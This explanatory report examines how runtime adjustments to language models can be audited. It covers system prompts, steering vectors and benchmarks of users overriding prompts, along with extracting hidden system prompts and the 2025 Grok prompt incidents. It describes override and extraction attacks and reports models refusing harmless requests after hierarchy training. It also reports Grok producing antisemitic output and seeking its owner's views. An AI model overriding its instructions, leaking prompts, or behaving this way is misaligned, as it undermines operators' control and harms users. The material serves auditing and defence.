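# How auditable and tamper-resistant are the ways of adjusting an AI model's behaviour at runtime?

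## What is being adjusted, and what would an auditor need to check?

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it, a long and costly process that sets billions of numbers called weights, and then serves it, which means running it on computers that answer requests. Training settles most of the model's values and habits, but whoever runs the model can still shift its behaviour while it is in service. Such a change, made without a new training run at that moment, is called a runtime adjustment.

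Five main mechanisms adjust a model's behaviour at runtime. A system prompt is text that the company puts in front of the conversation and that the model is trained to prioritise. A conditioning token is a short code or learned symbol that training has tied to a mode of behaviour. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's internal state. Weight interpolation means serving a model whose weights are a weighted average of those of two or more fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Decoding-time guidance alters the scores of the possible next words just before the software picks one.

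Anyone who wants to know why a model answered as it did has to look beyond the trained model. The adjustment that acted on a given answer may differ from the one the company documented or announced. How easily an outsider could notice the difference depends a good deal on where in the system the adjustment is made.

### From a question to an answer

gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, is a convenient one to follow because its internals are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a worked example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model receives far more than that question. First comes a system message, which introduces the model as ChatGPT, gives the date and contains the line "reasoning: low". Then comes a developer message with a request for a friendly tone and the description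 of a weather-lookup function. The user's question stands at the end. All of it forms one continuous stream, with reserved tokens (vocabulary entries meant only for the serving software) marking where each message begins and ends.

The system prompt, which acts at this stage, is just more text. It has authority because OpenAI trained the model to resolve conflicts between instructions in a fixed order, with system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. The line about reasoning is closer to a conditioning token. It is ordinary text, but OpenAI trained the model to think at greater or lesser length depending on the keyword. With the same weights and no tools, the model scored 50.4% at the low setting and 92.5% at the high setting on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and nobody could have predicted the size of this difference from the keywords alone.

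A tokenizer next cuts the stream into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model turns each token into a vector of 2,880 numbers and passes it through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream after layer $\ell$ is

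$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It computes new ones for every token, using weights that stay the same for every request.

Weight interpolation changes those weights before any request arrives. The provider takes two fine-tuned versions of one model, A and B, and serves $\theta = (1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two versions. A full record of the setting would need to include both parent models and $\lambda$.

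A steering vector changes a model's activations without changing its weights. After some layer $k$, the software replaces the residual stream's state $h_k$ with $h_k + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ its strength. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the model's parts communicate across layers and positions, which makes it a natural place to intervene. Every later layer computes its update from the shifted stream, so the final state differs by $\alpha v$ plus the resulting changes in those updates. An auditor who had $v$, $k$ and $\alpha$ would therefore know the complete setting but could not work out its effect by inspecting these values.

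After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If only two tokens are in contention, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. Decoding-time guidance that adds 1.5 to the lower score changes them to roughly 38% and 62%, which makes the second token more likely than the first. The software then samples a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Because the draw is random, two identical requests can produce different answers under the same setting, so a single odd answer is weak evidence that anything has changed.

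### The setting, its effect and whether it was in force

The provider runs the model, the deployer builds a product on it, the user talks to it, and the auditor checks it from outside. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anyone who downloads and runs gpt-oss-120b becomes the provider of that copy, and OpenAI can no longer add safeguards to it or revoke access.

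OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rulebook for model behaviour, contains a promise that makes a good test case. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI undertakes never to use system messages to compromise objectivity intentionally. An auditor checking this would first want the text of the system message. The auditor would then have to find out what that text does to the answers, which takes testing, especially as OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the rulebook. And there would remain the matter of whether this message, and no other, was in force when a particular user received a particular answer. A perfect copy of the text settles only the first point. (The word "intentionally" raises a further problem, which no inspection of the model would solve.)

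Even the company that writes a system prompt can be surprised by its effect. In April 2026 Anthropic added a plain English instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, setting word limits on the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and reran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

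The same episode shows how hard it can be to establish which setting is in force. The length limit was the last of three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and restored it on April 7, and between March 26 and April 10 a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic needed weeks even with full access, so a user with only a chat window had little chance of working out what had changed.

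A year earlier, it was similarly unclear how OpenAI had reduced flattery in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on April 25, 2025 made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, and the company began rolling it back on April 28. But Willison (2025) records in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* that an OpenAI employee had described the first fix as a change to the system message. Willison could compare the old and new system messages only because an outsider had extracted both. A user who noticed less flattery that week could not have told from the conversation whether the cause was a new system message or a return to older weights.

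The general problem for auditors is called configuration drift. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the same trained model can behave differently when the company changes its system prompts, its filters, the tools the model may use or the rules that route requests between models. An audit's findings may therefore not apply to the configuration the public uses, even if they were correct for the one examined.

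### Four properties and five adversaries

Four properties help compare the mechanisms. Transparency is how well a person who sees the setting can tell what it will do. Reversibility is whether removing the setting restores the earlier behaviour exactly. Bypassability is how easily a user can cancel, override or trigger the setting through ordinary input. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for an insider, deployer or supplier to change the setting unnoticed.

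Deleting a system prompt restores the model's earlier behaviour exactly only in a new conversation. The weights are unchanged, but in an existing conversation, any sentences the model wrote under the old prompt remain, and the model processes them again with every new token.

Several parties might interfere. A user may want the model to ignore its instructions. A rogue employee may edit the live configuration, which is how xAI explained changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. A deployer may describe one setting to customers and use another. The provider may mislead everyone else. The supplier of a downloaded component, such as fine-tuned weights or a ready-made steering vector, may have hidden something in it.

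How well a mechanism resists tampering depends on who is tampering. A steering vector is safer than a system prompt against a user but, unless the company keeps good records, less safe against an employee with access to the servers. A user can't delete a steering vector by typing, although their words also move the activations and might offset some of its effect. A system prompt is more exposed because it shares a stream of text with the user, who can argue with it. If an employee rewrites a line of the system prompt, any colleague who compares the two versions can see what changed and probably guess why. When the change is to a vector of 2,880 numbers, a colleague can see that the two versions differ but not much more.

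Dishonesty by the provider is the most expensive threat to rule out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust:

- An audit at level 1 lasts from a few weeks to a few months, relies mainly on queries to the model, and could cost $300,000 to $600,000. It cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, or any deliberate concealment.
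- Level 2 takes months and perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors confirm that the system they examined is the one in service, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.
- Level 3 involves years of access to the model's internals and automated monitoring for drift. It should catch most concealment, though not an attack on the monitoring itself.
- Level 4 adds tamper-evident logs and signed statements from secure hardware, and is the only level designed for a provider that exploits every opportunity to cheat.

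In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, and loosely estimated that either would cost several million dollars a year. Their proposal also excludes companies that only build on somebody else's model, so it would not cover a deployer who quietly rewrites a system prompt.

### What existing comparisons measure

Researchers have already compared ways of changing a model's behaviour, mostly from the standpoint of an engineer choosing a tool. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), argues that steering belongs alongside prompting and fine-tuning as a standard method of adaptation. It rates ten methods on eight criteria. The table gives its ratings for four of them: prompting; full fine-tuning, which retrains all the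 weights; low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small add-on to the weights; and difference-based steering, which obtains its vector by subtracting the activations for one kind of example from those for its opposite. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus that they consistently report a limitation or drawback, and a zero that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task.

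| Criterion | What it measures | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable behaviour across repeated trials and similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalization | Carry-over to situations absent from training | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | Change in the target behaviour with little spillover | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | Low cost in computing power | + | − | + | + |
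| Data efficiency | Good results from few examples | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | Several changes combine without interference | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | Ease of applying and evaluating the method | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | Undoing the change without lasting effects on the model | + | − | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues based these ratings on earlier papers, without new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive". Steering gets a plus for specificity, although one of the studies behind that rating found a loss of 2 to 4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Prompting gets a zero because small edits tend to disturb unrelated behaviour, and Anthropic's length limit is a good example of this.

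The reversibility row may not hold for deployed models. Ostermann and colleagues remark that reversibility is "rarely evaluated directly" because the answer is often trivial: fine-tuning is hard to reverse, and methods that leave the weights unchanged are easy to reverse. That seems right for a single copy of a model on a researcher's machine. But a company that has kept its old weights can serve them again, as OpenAI began to do three days after releasing an update that made its model flatter users. A steering vector is easy to remove, but an outsider may be unable to confirm that the provider has removed it.

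None of the eight criteria covers whether an outsider can verify the setting in force or whether a user can defeat it. Usability comes closest, since its definition mentions "transparency of behavior during analysis", but that analyst already has access to the model. The authors warn that steering can complicate attribution and accountability in deployed systems because operators can apply it dynamically, but the ratings don't reflect this risk. Prompting gets a plus for usability because anyone can write instructions in ordinary language, which also means a user can try to get the model to follow different instructions.

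## How firmly does a system prompt bind a model, and can users override it?

A model receives the system prompt and the user's words as one stream of text, and no code stops it from following the wrong one. In a computer running an operating system, by contrast, the processor keeps an ordinary program out of protected memory, however the program is written. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, an operating system's most privileged mode.

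Their remedy was training, which is still the usual one. Training makes some continuations likelier and others less likely, so the priority a model gives to the system prompt is a learned tendency. It can be strong, but measuring its strength requires testing the particular model. A few researchers have tried to build the distinction into the model's design. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) mentions one attempt, Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned label for system, user or data to the representation of each token. The model still has to learn in training how to treat each label.

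### How training instils the priority

In the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank the output of tools such as web searches. Users could not override a model that ignored all their instructions, but such a model would be useless, so the researchers trained on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if there was no sensible way to continue.

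Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the instruction hierarchy raised its resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training data. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without the training, worked far less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

OpenAI later added developer messages, ranked between system and user messages. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, states the resulting rule formally. $R_0$ is the set of all possible responses, and $A_k$ is the set of responses allowed by the role ranked $k$-th from the top. That role's instructions narrow the permitted responses to $R_k = R_{k-1} \cap A_k$, unless the two sets have nothing in common, in which case $R_k = R_{k-1}$.

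Suppose the system message demands an answer in JSON, a data format, and the user wants the word "kiwi" in it. Some responses satisfy both, so both instructions count. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no response satisfies both, and the user's instruction no longer counts. Trainers use this rule to decide which answers to reward. The model does not work through it when it answers.

Guo and colleagues train the habit by having a second model attack the first. The attacker gets a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, then tries messages on the current version of the model and revises them based on the results. A short Python program checks whether the model's answer followed the instruction. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects confusion about priority rather than a lack of skill. In some tasks, a refusal counts as a failure.

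After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the system message over the user's in 95% of test conflicts, up from 84%. Its success rate against human attackers who adapted as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. Ordinary chat quality fell, with the model's win rate in comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model dropping from 71% to 66%.

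The newest models resist overrides even better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness in tests where a user tries to override system or developer instructions, or about one success in 10,000 automated attempts, and describes the test as saturated. But OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the same line of automated attackers used in the test, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well the model resists people who invent new attacks.

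### When the user contradicts the prompt

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a broader comparison from the security company HiddenLayer, runs 499 scenarios five times each on 32 model configurations. In each scenario, a system prompt sets a rule and the user asks for something that would break it. Most of the requests are harmless in themselves, such as using a forbidden word, so a model's general safety training gives it little reason to refuse them. On average, the models followed the rule in 84.6% of cases. They succeeded 96.6% of the time when the request was compatible with the rule, so most of the failures do seem to come from the conflict.

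The average covers very different models, and the wording of the rule mattered a great deal. The table gives compliance in percent. Its last two columns use the same 99 scenarios, in which the user directly challenges the rule. The strengthened version adds clauses such as an instruction to ignore override attempts.

| Model | All conflicts with the user | Rule stated plainly | Rule strengthened |
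|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 33.1 | 70.6 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 93.2 |

This seems to conflict with earlier results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, as showing that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helps little, and Wallace and colleagues found much the same. One possible explanation is that a general statement of who outranks whom is a weaker cue than a warning attached to the relevant rule. Another is that the models are newer. Either way, two prompts that a reader would take to impose the same rule can differ by 15 percentage points in how often the model follows it, and for Qwen by more than 37.

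More text does not always improve compliance, though. When McCauley and colleagues also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, mean compliance fell back to 85.0%. They counted an answer as a failure if it kept the rule but used the wrong refusal, so the drop does not show that the model broke the rule more often.

Models also follow some rules more reliably than others. They followed limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. On average, they followed a rule slightly less often when a request would break it without mentioning it (83.1%) than when the user openly challenged it (85.8%). For Grok 4.20, the gap was ten points.

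*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models responded more to social cues, such as claims of authority or expertise, than to formal markers of priority. Forged role markers are a related weakness, but they belong in the discussion of conditioning tokens.

### When instructions pile up

Every scenario in IH-Benchmark has a single user message and usually tests one rule. Real system prompts can contain dozens of rules, and models fail to follow some of them even when no one is trying to override them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) added more and more if-then rules to the prompt of a real choose-your-own-adventure game. The performance of every recent model it tested approached zero, although no two instructions conflicted.

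Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, repeated the exercise with five newer models. Each had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules at once, all checkable by a program, such as a word count or a forbidden word. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its answers with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and 0% with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 31% with 40 rules and 2% with 80.

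Requiring a flawless answer is a harsh standard, because a model that kept each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers. The share of individual instructions kept is more useful to an auditor, who usually cares about one particular rule. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the measurements so far, including IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to work up to 500 given words into a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. At 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones. A deployer could therefore weaken a safety rule without editing it by putting a hundred others in front of it, and a colleague comparing the two versions of the prompt would see only additions.

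Eliav also moved the same rules from the system prompt into the user's message. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku followed them 6.6 points better in the user's message, Gemini Flash followed them 8.7 points worse, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Placing rules in the system prompt therefore does not reliably make a model follow them better. The system prompt's privileged position seems to matter mainly when instructions conflict.

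All such compliance scores depend on how the answers are marked. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions at a time, in which an AI judge passed 65.7% of the answers and a program passed 21.3%. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), when system and user prompts conflict, AI judges tend to prefer the answer that obeys the user and breaks the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues checked their judge against 300 answers that people had labelled, and its verdicts matched every label. An auditor would have to do a similar check before trusting automated marks.

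### When conversations grow long

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations and checked after each turn whether the model still followed its earlier instructions. Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26% from the first turn to the last with one instruction, 38% with three instructions given at the start, and 63% when instructions were added one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% of its accuracy with a single instruction. All the instructions came from the user, so the results apply to system prompts only by analogy.

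Studies of assigned roles provide more direct evidence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports a finding by Li and colleagues that models drift significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds. They suspected that attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows, because the prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model is processing. In *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of spoken role-play, even the strongest model first fell out of its role at turn 10.4 on average, about halfway through a typical conversation.

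Researchers disagree about how far the decline goes. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. *IHBench* (2026) tested voice assistants that have to follow a set workflow, and 24 of 26 configurations got worse as the conversation went on. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5. The steering method in *DIAL* (2026) also weakened over ten turns. An auditor who asks only single questions will probably overestimate how well a prompt holds in long conversations, and a provider that repeats its instructions at intervals may do better in long sessions than the single-question results suggest.

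### What a recited prompt is worth

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026). Providers have legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting their methods and making safeguards harder to get around. But the instruction to keep the prompt secret is usually part of the prompt itself, so it binds the model no more firmly than the other instructions there.

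Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had an AI coding agent question 41 commercial models through ordinary chat access, and counted every model's system prompt as extracted. In separate experiments on four leading models with known prompts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6.0%, and a longer defence that described the types of attack reduced it by 18.4%. A provider should assume that determined users can get at least the gist of a hidden prompt, and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

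The same result is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues did not have the real prompts of the 41 models. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts, and attempts by different routes, produced texts of similar meaning, so a model that invented the same plausible prompt every time would pass. Many of the 41 were open-weight models that the agent reached through a reseller, and some of these may have had no hidden prompt to recover. In 26.8% of cases the model named the wrong company as its developer, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the extracted text.

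Zheng and colleagues compared one production prompt, recovered from a component of Claude Code, with the original in the software package. The two scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, though the wording differed. That is impressive for an attack, but it may not be enough for an audit, because a paraphrase can easily lose a clause, and a single clause telling the model to ignore override attempts can change how often a rule holds.

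A model's denial that it has a system message doesn't prove that there isn't one, either. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to act as if it could not see the system message. If a user asked about the first message in the chat, the model was supposed to reply that the user's own question was the first.

Extracting a system prompt gives an outsider something specific to test. If several people recover the same unusual instruction from separate accounts, an auditor can check whether the model's answers fit it and ask the provider about it. But extracted text, like the text Willison used to compare ChatGPT's prompts, goes out of date quickly. Neumann and colleagues count several edits to the prompt of xAI's Grok in one week of July 2025. Extracted text also describes at most the prompt of one session, and it leaves out any adjustment made by other means, such as a steering vector.

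### Taking the prompt away

Deleting a system prompt removes its effect completely from new conversations, but not necessarily from conversations that began under it. Suppose a shop deletes a line in its assistant's prompt that told it to favour one brand. A customer who resumes an earlier conversation brings back several answers praising that brand. Wallace and colleagues rank a model's own earlier answers below the user's messages, so these answers have no authority, but they can still serve as examples. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found that models followed early instructions just as well or better in longer recordings. It attributes this partly to the models' earlier answers, which already followed the instructions and which the models could imitate. The test did not involve deleting an instruction, so how long the imitation would continue after a deletion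 is unknown.

Replacing an instruction may work better than deleting it. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an instruction in the middle of a conversation, accuracy on the new one returned to its first-turn level, but then declined faster than before.

A change to a system prompt is easy to hide because it is easy to undo. A deployer can add an instruction for an afternoon and then remove it, leaving no trace in the model itself. The evidence would be in the deployer's logs, if there are any, and in any conversations that users kept.

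## Does a published system prompt show what is actually running?

If a company publishes its system prompt with a log of every change, outsiders don't have to extract the prompt themselves, which is unreliable. In principle, the log would also record a short-lived edit that leaves no trace in the model. The best-documented test of this is at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Three changes to Grok's instructions caused public scandals in 2025, two before xAI began publishing its prompts officially and one after.

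### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of X, the social network where Grok answers questions in public, noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk controlled both X and xAI. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation of Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. An employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. (The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, dates the episode to February 2024. But Nolan's article appeared on February 24, 2025, a week after xAI released Grok 3, the version involved.)

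Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, and he had a point. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI's own reviewers had missed the edit. Outsiders caught it because they could access the prompt. However, xAI was not openly displaying the prompt, which included an instruction never to show it to users. Babuschkin described this instruction as a way to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

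By April 13, Grok had also stopped naming Musk and Trump when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X. The Decoder got the same cautious answer from two versions of Grok, even after rephrasing the question, and inferred a deliberate change. Either a new prompt or further training could have produced the change.

The second scandal began on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours, people who asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's code review, and xAI did not name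 the person who made it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and their history, to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

The repository was already public when the third scandal broke. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added a published instruction over the July 4 weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Anyone reading the repository could easily suspect the new instruction. xAI deleted it on July 9, and the next day Willison named it and a neighbouring instruction as the most likely cause.

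xAI's own investigation blamed something else. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code update late on July 7 had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about giving offence did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts.

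If xAI's account is right, careful readers of the repository had blamed the wrong line. The company's later edits fit that account. Excerpts reproduced by Neumann and colleagues show that on July 12 xAI added a sentence much like the one it had deleted three days earlier, again allowing politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. It would hardly have done this if it thought the original sentence was to blame. Some people doubted that any prompt could be the whole explanation, and readers can learn little from a published prompt about how readily the model behind it will go wrong. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small edit to the prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism.

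### How text can be missing from the repository

At the time, xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would stop staff from forgetting to publish a new prompt, but it might not have prevented the July gap, because the old instructions came in through a change to the surrounding code. An automatic copy of the main prompt file would miss anything that other code added afterwards. A complete copy would have to be made at the last step, once the software has assembled everything it will send to the model.

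Grok's published files are also Jinja templates, which are texts with placeholders that software fills in for each request, often with something harmless such as today's date. If a published template ended with a placeholder called "additional context", the published text could be authentic and the model could still receive a paragraph that nobody outside the company had seen. Readers would need to know what can go into each placeholder, and under what conditions, before they could treat the file as the full prompt.

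A deployer that publishes its entire system prompt in good faith may still leave out text that it does not know its product is sending to the model. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets developers connect their own software to the model. GPT-5 answered correctly, and did so again, in French, after Willison supplied a system prompt that said only to speak French. OpenAI's software was evidently adding text of its own. Another user extracted what looked like this text, which included a default wordiness setting of 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the extract, but GPT-5 also put its setting at about 3.

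One way to check a published system prompt is to extract the prompt from the model and compare the two. A match may not confirm that the published prompt is the one running, because a model with web access can find that prompt online and repeat it. In July 2025, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, reported that it refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, then added two corrections. The refusal may have been a display fault, and a prompt that another user obtained may have come from a web search that found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4.

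### What a change log can prove

A public log is good evidence that the company presented a particular text as its prompt, but weaker evidence of when it did so. Git, the software that keeps such logs, accepts whatever date a person enters for a change. Willison openly used this feature in April 2026, when he had an AI coding tool turn Anthropic's page of published prompts into a browsable history with what he called "fake git commit dates". Copies that outsiders saved at the time are better evidence of the date, and they would also expose a company that later rewrote its log.

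The log is most useful when the published text contains the instruction that caused a problem or the one meant to fix it. Later in July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects such as abortion. The official prompt did not tell it to, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis and published the change on GitHub. Outsiders could read the new line and repeat the questions to see whether it worked. The log would not have helped them find the cause, which apparently lay in the model's own tendencies.

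Publication also makes cheating riskier, because a company caught running a different prompt from the one it published has misled the public. If it had kept its prompt secret, it could have changed it without contradicting anything it had said. But someone has to detect the difference, and the log cannot show that the published text reached the model or that every user got the same version. Most importantly, it cannot show that nothing else was added, such as more text or a steering vector. An answer that breaks a published rule doesn't prove there was a hidden edit either, because models also break rules that are in their real prompts. A statistical test of the model's answers, like the one researchers have run on Grok 4's prompt, can provide some evidence, and a cryptographic commitment could bind a provider to a prompt it keeps hidden.

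### Who publishes, and what they leave out

The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for whether companies publish the actual system prompts of their deployed models, with version histories and the reasons for the design. In November 2025, it found some transparency at Anthropic and xAI, but none about the prompts of frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

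Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes. These prompts don't apply to developers who use Claude through the API, and in 2025 the published text left out the descriptions of the tools available to the model. xAI's repository covered more kinds of use. It included the prompts for Grok's replies on X and some text that xAI inserts for API customers.

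Little seems to have improved in 2026. In April, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. That leaves out xAI, whose GitHub page still listed its prompt repository in October 2025, though it is unclear whether xAI was keeping it up to date by then. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again praises Anthropic for its published prompts. It lists no such progress for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and no progress of any kind for xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh.

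Coding tools are a partial exception. OpenAI has published its instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. Mistral released the source code of its own coding agent in December 2025, with the main prompts in separate, readable files. Both agents run on the user's computer, so a technically skilled user can inspect the prompt they send. The provider can still add to the prompt after receiving it, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

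The indicator measures a company's willingness to publish its prompt, but doesn't test whether the published prompt is the real one. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In its November 2025 entry for xAI, it says the company regularly releases the full text of Grok's prompt. Four months earlier, by xAI's own account, Grok had been running on instructions that were missing from the repository.

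Even Anthropic, the most open of these companies, planned to adjust its model in secret. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests related to developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. It would do this without telling the user, "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (training a small add-on to the weights). Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

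Researchers protested, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. Anthropic then replaced the passage in its *System Card* (2026), where a changelog records that an earlier version described the original safeguards.

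Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though only deep in a long document. But under that policy, a user could have read every published prompt without knowing whether the service had altered the prompt for their request.

### What governments can ask to see

A government can demand more than a company chooses to publish, especially when it is the customer. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out what US federal agencies should ask of companies that sell them language models. Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued it to implement an executive order that requires such models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

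The neutrality rule bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An instruction to argue for one party might therefore be acceptable if it is openly displayed, but not if it is hidden in a system prompt.

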